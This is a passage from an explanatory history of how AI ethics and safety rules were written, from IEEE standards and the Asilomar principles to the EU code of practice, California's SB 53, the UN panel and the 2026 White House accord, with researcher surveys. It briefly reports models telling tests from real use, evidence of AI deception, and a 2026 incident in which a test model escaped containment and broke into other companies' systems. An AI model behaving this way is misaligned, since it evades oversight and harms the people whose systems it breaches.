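Unlike ACM, IEEE had a large standards organisation, which started a programme on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. Several hundred volunteers contributed to the programme's main text, *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE published drafts for comment in December 2016 and December 2017, and the first full edition in March 2019. That edition's eight general principles include human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, and transparency.

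Working groups then began to turn these ideas into technical standards. One, IEEE 7000, published in 2021, sets out a design process in which a company identifies the people its system could affect, finds out what they value, ranks those values, turns them into design requirements and records how it met them. Another, IEEE 7001, grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, such as users and accident investigators. At one of the middle grades, a user can ask the system why it just did something and get an immediate answer.

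In 2022 ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, adopted IEEE 7000 as their own standard. This was the clearest case in these years of another institution adopting a society's text on AI ethics. IEEE 7000 is voluntary and governs a procedure, so a company could follow every step and still build a harmful product. Complying with an IEEE standard also does not by itself create a presumption that a product meets the AI Act, because the Act reserves that effect for standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request.

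### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology invited more than 100 people to Asilomar to see whether the AI community had a shared vision. Most were AI researchers from universities and companies, and others came from economics, law and philosophy. The nonprofit had no members to consult. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how it arrived at a list:

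1. Staff collected proposals from existing reports and condensed them into draft principles.
2. They surveyed the invited participants before the meeting and revised the draft heavily.
3. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added some and wrote rival versions of others.
4. All the participants were then surveyed on every version, and the institute kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

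This procedure was more careful than the hurried show of hands in 1975. But the organisers had chosen the voters, so 90% support among them is weak evidence of support in the field. A threshold that high also favours statements that are hard to oppose, such as the principle that reads, in full, "There should be constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers."

Even signatories disagreed about the principle that warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but said it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about lost jobs. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought researchers should assume AI would become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

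The institute then opened the list for signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) counts 1,200 researchers in AI and robotics and 2,342 other people, and the page's running total has since reached 5,720. The institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) named leading researchers at Google, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI as supporters. It described the signatories as "AI researchers and experts", although by the institute's count about two thirds were not AI researchers.

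In August 2018, the California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy, but as a resolution it created no duties for anyone. In 2023 the state Assembly approved a similar text by 74 votes to 0 and sent it to the Senate, according to the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). The principles often appear in later lists of AI ethics documents, but no binding rule before 2023 can be traced to them.

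In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) compare the 2017 meeting with its 1975 namesake. They accept the common criticism that in 1975 a closed group of experts defined the problem and left the public to accept the answer. They argue that the 2017 meeting repeated this fault and added new ones. The biologists had at least discussed laboratory hazards, which some of them understood. The AI meeting, in their view, dwelt on speculative dangers from future superintelligence while existing systems were already contributing to discrimination and surveillance. They note that prominent critics of such systems, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, neither attended nor signed.

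The complaint about who took part is well founded, but the complaint about content is weaker, since only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues. Others cover privacy, the use of AI in courts, and autonomous weapons. The principles' main defect is that they are too vague to guide a developer. The 1975 statement, by contrast, assigned types of experiment to levels of containment. NIH could make the resulting rules a condition of its grants, whereas no funder had similar power over AI research in 2017.

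In a 2008 *Nature* article about the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, Paul Berg wrote that most scientists doing this research in the 1970s worked in public institutions, and so could meet and speak freely. He advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work with the public on new technologies as early as possible, warning that once corporate scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late." In 2023, Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* connected his argument to AI, adding that most AI scientists work for private companies.

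Berg must have used "public" to mean publicly funded, because his own university, Stanford, is private. His contrast holds up in that sense. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Company researchers can still sign principles, and their signatures may carry more weight because they build the systems. But they sign as individuals, and their employers decide what to release.

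### The EU's expert group

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. In its call for members, the Commission had planned for up to 30 people and made clear that their work would not bind it.

Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Google, Nokia and Airbus, or 26 including lobby groups. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection or civil rights. Breton (2022), the commissioner responsible, defended the balance in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, which gave the final membership as 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies. He said the group needed companies of different sizes from several sectors, and that the Commission had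 checked the declarations of interest of members who served as individuals. Outsiders could not repeat this check because, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release the declarations on the grounds that they contained personal data.

The main dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draft them. Metzinger says industry members then pressed to delete the term throughout. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association DIGITALEUROPE, as one of those responsible. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the group's diversity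 and called its result a breakthrough.

The final guidelines of April 2019 listed the proposed red lines as examples of "critical concerns". Metzinger (2019) had already complained in slides for the European Parliament that the text was "strongly industry-dominated". He accused industry of using ethics debates as decoration for an investment strategy in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

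Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives a more favourable account. Smuha coordinated the group for the Commission, so she had a stake in its reputation. The group had to adopt its texts by consensus where possible, which made it hard for one faction to impose its view. Any member could publish a dissent, but nobody did. The guidelines also say that a system should not go ahead in its planned form if no ethically acceptable trade-off can be found.

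Smuha adds that the most heated arguments often did not divide industry from everyone else. Her main example is the debate over whether to mention the risks of artificial general intelligence, which lasted until the final hour of the members' last meeting. According to Klöver and Fanta, the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave if a section on these risks stayed in, and the group cut it to a footnote. But this example does not address Metzinger and Pachl's complaint, which was about the red lines. A consensus rule also lets a determined minority remove a sentence, and industry held almost half the seats.

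The group's firmer second report, in June 2019, advised the EU to consider compulsory audits and prior checks for AI that significantly affects people's lives, and called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. According to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, the Commission's first response, a white paper of February 2020, disappointed many of the group's members, who felt it mostly ignored their detailed proposals. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, came closer to the deleted red lines.

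| Proposed red line | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harmful treatment |
| Automated identification by face recognition | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions; many other uses classed as high-risk |
| AI that hides what it is | Allowed, but providers must generally make sure that people know they are dealing with AI |
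| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military uses |

The guidelines also influenced the Act's text. In the preamble, *Recital 7* (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) calls for the rules on high-risk systems to take them into account, and *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) repeats the group's seven principles. A preamble creates no duties, but several of the principles, including human oversight, technical robustness and data governance, have counterparts in the binding articles. The Act mostly left the principle on society and the environment to voluntary codes.

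If Metzinger and Pachl described the deletion of the red lines accurately, it looks like a successful attempt by industry to weaken advice, by Carpenter and Moss's test. But it is poor evidence that industry captured the law. Metzinger feared that companies would use the ethics debate to delay or prevent regulation, but the Commission proposed a binding law two years after the guidelines appeared. Companies may still have gained some time, because the group paused work on its policy recommendations for several months to finish the guidelines.

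### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences had more direct influence over researchers, because careers in machine learning depend on having papers accepted there. In 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger ACM members, proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted a version of this idea in 2020. Every paper had to include a "broader impact" statement on ethical questions and the possible good and bad consequences for society. Researchers doing theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply to them. Reviewers could refer papers to ethics specialists, and the conference rejected four of that year's more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

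Carina Prunkl and colleagues wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 that they thought the exercise could teach researchers to anticipate harm and help them communicate with policymakers. But they noted that authors had little guidance, limited time and an interest in presenting their work favourably. An expert in training neural networks may also not know how an employer or a police force will use one.

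In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors reported whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society and answered questions about consent for data and reproducibility. They could answer no and give a reason. The change made compliance easier and put ethics next to matters that reviewers already knew how to judge, but it let authors address ethics in one line.

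The conference had power only over people who wanted to publish there. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model, appeared at NeurIPS in 2020 with a long section on misuse, bias and energy use. When the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published its own report and withheld the details of how it trained the model, citing competition and safety.

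## Safety researchers in the writing of AI rules, 2023–2026

Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2017 Asilomar meeting, published an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, although some early signatures were fake. No major company paused its training. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI.

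Neither text contained anything an agency could adopt as a rule, but officials now had a list of famous scientists who were worried. Over the next three years, governments that wanted advice on advanced AI mostly picked individuals and formed panels around them. They seldom asked ACM, IEEE or AAAI to nominate anyone. Two likely reasons are that a government can appoint a chair in a week and that safety researchers had no society of their own.

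### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park for the first summit on AI safety. The participants backed a shared scientific report, and Britain appointed Bengio to chair it. About 30 governments, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated people to an advisory panel. Bengio's team recruited the writers, and Britain's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat. Panel members could comment on drafts, but the writers had full control of the text.

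An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each with about 100 contributors. The project is an evidence synthesis, which gathers and weighs existing findings without trying to bring experts to an agreed position. Where researchers disagree about a risk, it describes the disagreement. It makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments with very different views to take part.

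The 2026 edition concentrates on new risks from general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. It reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It also reports that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing severe risks. Because the field was changing too fast for an annual report, the team had issued two shorter updates in late 2025.

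Bengio and his co-writers describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, while those who wait for firm evidence may act too late. This describes the problem fairly, but writers who are not allowed to make recommendations cannot help officials much in choosing which error to risk. The United States took part in the first edition of their report but declined to back the second, according to *Time*.

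Nobody has traced a binding rule to the International AI Safety Report. The EU's code of practice covers many of the same dangers, and Yoshua Bengio worked on both, but this overlap doesn't show that the report shaped the code. The preamble to the AI Act already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and negotiators had settled that text before the interim version of the report appeared.

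### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Providers must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act deals with all of this in a few lines and leaves the details to a code of practice, which the Commission's AI Office organised as follows:

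1. In the summer of 2024 the office invited applications. It chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups and admitted nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.
2. The chairs wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each one, and the companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the chairs.
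3. The chairs delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.
4. The Commission and a board of member states judged the code adequate on 1 August, the day before the duties took effect.

The chairs applied as individuals, not as representatives of a society. They included Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit.

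Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; serious cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, and it may release the model only if it judges the risk to be lower. It must normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available. After a serious incident, it must make a first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

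The chairs wrote the text, but they needed the Commission to approve it and companies to sign it. Campaign groups complained that the third draft let companies choose whether to consider risks such as large-scale discrimination. In the final version, companies must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but only the four risks listed above are compulsory in every case. Those four are also the ones safety researchers had studied most. The choice may reflect the chairs' expertise as much as any pressure from companies, and the published drafts do not show which mattered more.

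Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code is an accepted way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went far beyond the Act, so it has to show compliance by other means. No other group of safety researchers in these years wrote as much detailed text with legal consequences.

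### A panel that can raise the alarm, and late standards

The AI Act also gives outside scientists a continuing role in enforcement. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office on classifying and testing models. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert", and the office may then demand information or evaluate the model. FDA device panels mostly answer the agency's questions, whereas the European panel can raise questions the regulator would rather avoid, although the Commission picks the panel's members and decides what to do next.

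Technical standards are supposed to supply the details for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. National standards organisations send the experts to the joint committee, and many of them work for companies. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's official journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the rules it covers, which is not true of IEEE's own standards.

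The private committee drafting the standards missed its deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's rules for job screening and similar uses by up to 16 months, partly because companies still had no standards to follow. Safety researchers were less involved in the standards than in the code, probably because standards work takes years of meetings and rarely does much for an academic career.

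### The California group

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that did not. The same day, he announced that experts would advise California on a better approach. He chose three people to lead them: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court and head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

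The draft of March 2025 and the final version of that June were firmer than the bill's supporters had reason to expect, since Li had publicly opposed the bill before the veto. The group argued that lawmakers should not simply trust companies' statements about safety, and cited the tobacco and energy industries as evidence of what happens when an industry keeps its knowledge of harm to itself. It took no position on any particular bill.

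Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he rewrote it to follow the group's advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| The group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose how they manage risk | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model |
| Outsiders should be able to assess the risks | Developers must describe any outside assessment, but none is compulsory |
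| The law should protect whistleblowers | Employees who deal with safety may report catastrophic dangers without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel |
| The state should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Thresholds should not rest on computing power alone | The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |

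The experts' advice on outside assessment was weakened the most in the process. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause, and the experts had no vote or formal way to object.

The group's influence is easier to document than that of most advisers in this period. Wiener said he was following its report, the statute mentions the group by name, and the amendments came within weeks of the report's publication. The governor had also appointed the group himself, which made a second veto awkward. Its legitimacy came largely from him, since no society, legislature or public process helped choose its leaders.

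In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws that the federal government might challenge, and the Justice Department set up a task force for such cases the next month, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

### A scientific panel at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Member states had promised such a body a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology.

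Negotiators argued mainly about the independence of the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Negotiators widely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Governments also confined UN agencies to administrative support, because the agencies compete for money and mandates and might have used the panel to strengthen their own positions. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a resolution that did not settle how the panel's rules of procedure would be made.

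More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a list, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Members serve for three years as individuals, though four of them work mainly for large US technology companies. Bengio became co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

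By then a few people had helped to write several of the main texts on advanced AI. Bengio led the safety report, one of the EU code's working groups and the UN panel. Bommasani was a vice-chair for the code and a lead writer of the California report. Daniel Privitera, who led the writing of the first safety report, was also a vice-chair for the code. These people know the subject well, and the overlap keeps the texts consistent. But agreement between the texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people made the same judgments each time. The group is more like an epistemic community in Haas's sense than a set of delegates from a field.

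The UN's AI panel works much faster than the bodies it was modelled on. Oweke notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, and that governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries. The AI panel must report every year, and may publish shorter briefs between reports with less scientific checking. Governments do not approve its text, which protects its credibility but gives them less reason to feel bound by the findings.

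The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including the state of the science, work, human rights and child safety. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also concluded that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The safety report describes essentially the same dilemma.

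In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and said that science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa objected to who controls the technology, arguing that the pressures behind AI's rapid development will not be what brings people its benefits.

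The panel's members first met on 3 March, so they had about four months to cover all seven areas, and delegates had less than a week to read the result. The report could give the Geneva talks a common starting point but could hardly have changed positions that governments had already prepared. It has produced no binding text, and the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027.

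### What the older bodies did

The US National Academies continued to produce reports in their usual way. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists work on the responsible use of AI in research, employment, biotechnology and cybersecurity. Kearney, who was writing for the academies, describes them as "at the forefront" of efforts to understand AI. None of the listed projects deals mainly with how to keep control of an advanced model, the question that most occupied the newer panels.

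The biotechnology study came closest to safety researchers' concerns. The Biden administration had ordered it in 2023, fearing that AI would help people make biological weapons. The committee reported in March 2025 that existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins but not a new virus from scratch, and that the lack of suitable data was a major obstacle. It recommended watching for new data that might remove that obstacle, which gave officials something specific to monitor. However, its finding about what AI tools cannot do is likely to become outdated quickly.

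The academies generally struggled to work quickly. Congress had ordered the study of AI and employment in a law of January 2021, and the committee took almost four years to finish it, during which ChatGPT appeared. For cybersecurity in 2026, the academies used a quicker format, the rapid expert consultation, in which a small group answers a narrow question without a full committee's long deliberation. The group concluded that AI would increase the risks in the near term but could, with investment and coordination, make computer systems safer in the long run. That conclusion is plausible, but so general that officials could cite it to support very different policies.

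The membership societies mostly used channels open to everyone. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025, ACM's US policy committee and IEEE-USA, the US policy arm of the engineering society IEEE, both responded. About 10,000 other people and organisations also did, so any similarity between a society's proposals and the July 2025 plan is weak evidence of its influence.

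IEEE had more to offer in standards. In 2025 it published IEEE 3119, which sets out how a public body should buy AI systems, including what to ask vendors and how to monitor a system after purchase. A government can apply the standard without a new law by writing it into contracts. AAAI published a long report on the future of AI research in March 2025. Its sections on safety and ethics are mainly for researchers deciding what to study, and contain little that a regulator could turn into a rule.

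Many members of the government panels presumably belong to one or more of these societies, but they do not answer to the societies. ACM members who dislike an ACM position can complain to its officers or vote for others, while machine-learning researchers who disagree with Bengio's panels have no comparable remedy. A recent proposal that the NeurIPS conference form consensus positions is partly meant to fill that gap.

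### Two appeals in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories had seen this work from inside, and some took a risk by asking Washington to help slow their employers' main project. Many members of the public shared their concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

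The second appeal followed a series of accidents. That summer an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other platforms. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI during tests and to keep a record of failures. They wanted companies to report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports to become public eventually so that others could learn from them.

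David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that the drafters had first consulted people in both AI and computer security. This gave the letter a firmer base of expertise than the 2023 pause letter. Security specialists have long recorded flaws and breaches in a common format. The request was also narrow enough for an agency to carry out.

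Existing rules require only limited reporting and public disclosure of AI incidents. Under California's SB 53, an incident in which a developer loses control of a model counts as critical only if it causes death or injury, so a test model that breaks into another company's computers may not qualify. The state also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but companies report them to the AI Office, not the public.

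By early December, no government had created the body the scientists asked for. Two weeks before the letter, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a similar one, a "technology stability board" that would oversee testing and model releases and receive incident reports.

The US government chose a national system. Two days after the letter, the leaders of a new White House task force warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The letter came too late to have caused this plan. The scientists wanted a shared public record, whereas the task force wanted companies to tell the government quickly.

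The administration moved in the opposite direction from the employees' larger request, which was to support tools for slowing AI development. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Trump had already said that AI firms should police themselves.

### The White House accord

Trump made that remark on 29 September 2026, the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The two-page accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

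The companies agreed to four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
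- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

This is close to how banks and other large companies already manage financial risk, and three of the four layers are inside the company. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

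The four officials who lead the task force are not scientists. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a lawyer by training. For expertise, the task force turned to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, whose members the president appoints. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force asked the council for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Trump also spoke of a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it.

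The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to hold its board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

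The companies are to write the January standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying that the signatories "committed to having in place" the standards, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies would set them. As news outlets described them, the published commitments include no drafting role for NIST, a standards committee, a national academy or a scientific society.

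It is less clear whether the six companies will write one text or six. The word "internal" suggests each will have its own, but the promise to develop standards together could lead to a common version. They could work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the forum, but the larger outlets did not mention this.

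Safety researchers employed by the companies will presumably do much of the drafting. They know the models better than any outside committee could, and they can borrow from the frameworks several of these companies have already written for the EU and California. But their managers can overrule them, and no outside body has to approve the result. With medical devices, by contrast, the FDA decides which industry standards to recognise.

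Each company will also choose its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards, so the auditor may have little to measure the company against except rules the company wrote for itself. A strict auditor could still expose a company that breaks its own rules. But outsiders would have to read the rules to judge whether they are strict enough, and the reported commitments do not require the companies to publish them.

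## Who speaks for AI researchers, 2022–2026

The experts who wrote most of the official texts on advanced AI served as individuals, and no society had elected them. Surveys of their colleagues help show how typical their views were, although researchers' answers vary considerably depending on the question.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI (the most capable systems).

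A larger survey found a more cheerful profession. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe how their team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. Some of the main results were:

- 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.
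- Two thirds thought the people who create AI systems should answer for their effects in the real world.
- Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images.
- A majority thought the technology industry had too big a part in setting research priorities. Respondents wanted more government money for work on healthcare and education, and were much less keen on military AI.

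The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, since a researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly. Researchers' opinions may also have changed in the two years between the surveys. The UCL team published its paper in March 2026, but its respondents answered before OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering.

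O'Donovan and colleagues also review other recent work. In a study published in 2025, Luye Bao and co-workers surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive. In a survey of 475 members of the AI society AAAI, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work.

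The evidence on regulation is thinner. The Pew Research Center found that the 1,013 AI experts it surveyed, like the public, wanted more regulation. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about AI that might have feelings or other experiences of its own, found that researchers were less supportive than the public of governments regulating such systems now. On a scale from −2 to 2, about 250 researchers averaged −0.09, while the public averaged 0.81. Researchers were more supportive of safeguards that developers would adopt themselves, at 0.79. Few of them work on machine experience, so these results are weak evidence of their views on rules for weapons or cyberattacks.

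### Two ways of asking about extinction

The best-known earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 to forecast AI's progress and effects. Journalists and campaigners have used this survey and the UCL one to support nearly opposite claims about how much researchers fear extinction.

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
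|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online since 2020 |
| Response rate | 15% | 4.3% |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Question | How likely is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
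| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |

The UCL paper gives its response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey and started it.

Both results can be true. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. The UCL question allowed one answer, and the most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 free-text replies. The team put another 4% under "alignment and control", the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values. Because one reply could have up to three labels, the two groups may overlap, and together they make up at most 7.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, presents the figure in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential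 threat of AI?* as a corrective to media hype but concedes that it "doesn’t tell the full story".

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because it treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. Some of the 2023 forecasts did depend heavily on how the question was asked. Half the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which it would reach a given likelihood. For machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about automating every occupation.

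The answers on extinction were steadier. The group that ran the 2023 survey defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that four versions of the question all produced medians of 5% or 10%. The survey's invitation did not mention risk, and people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so a keen minority probably did not produce the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that AI Impacts took money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for campaigns about existential risk. AI Impacts replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. The result from less interested respondents is a better defense than this reply.

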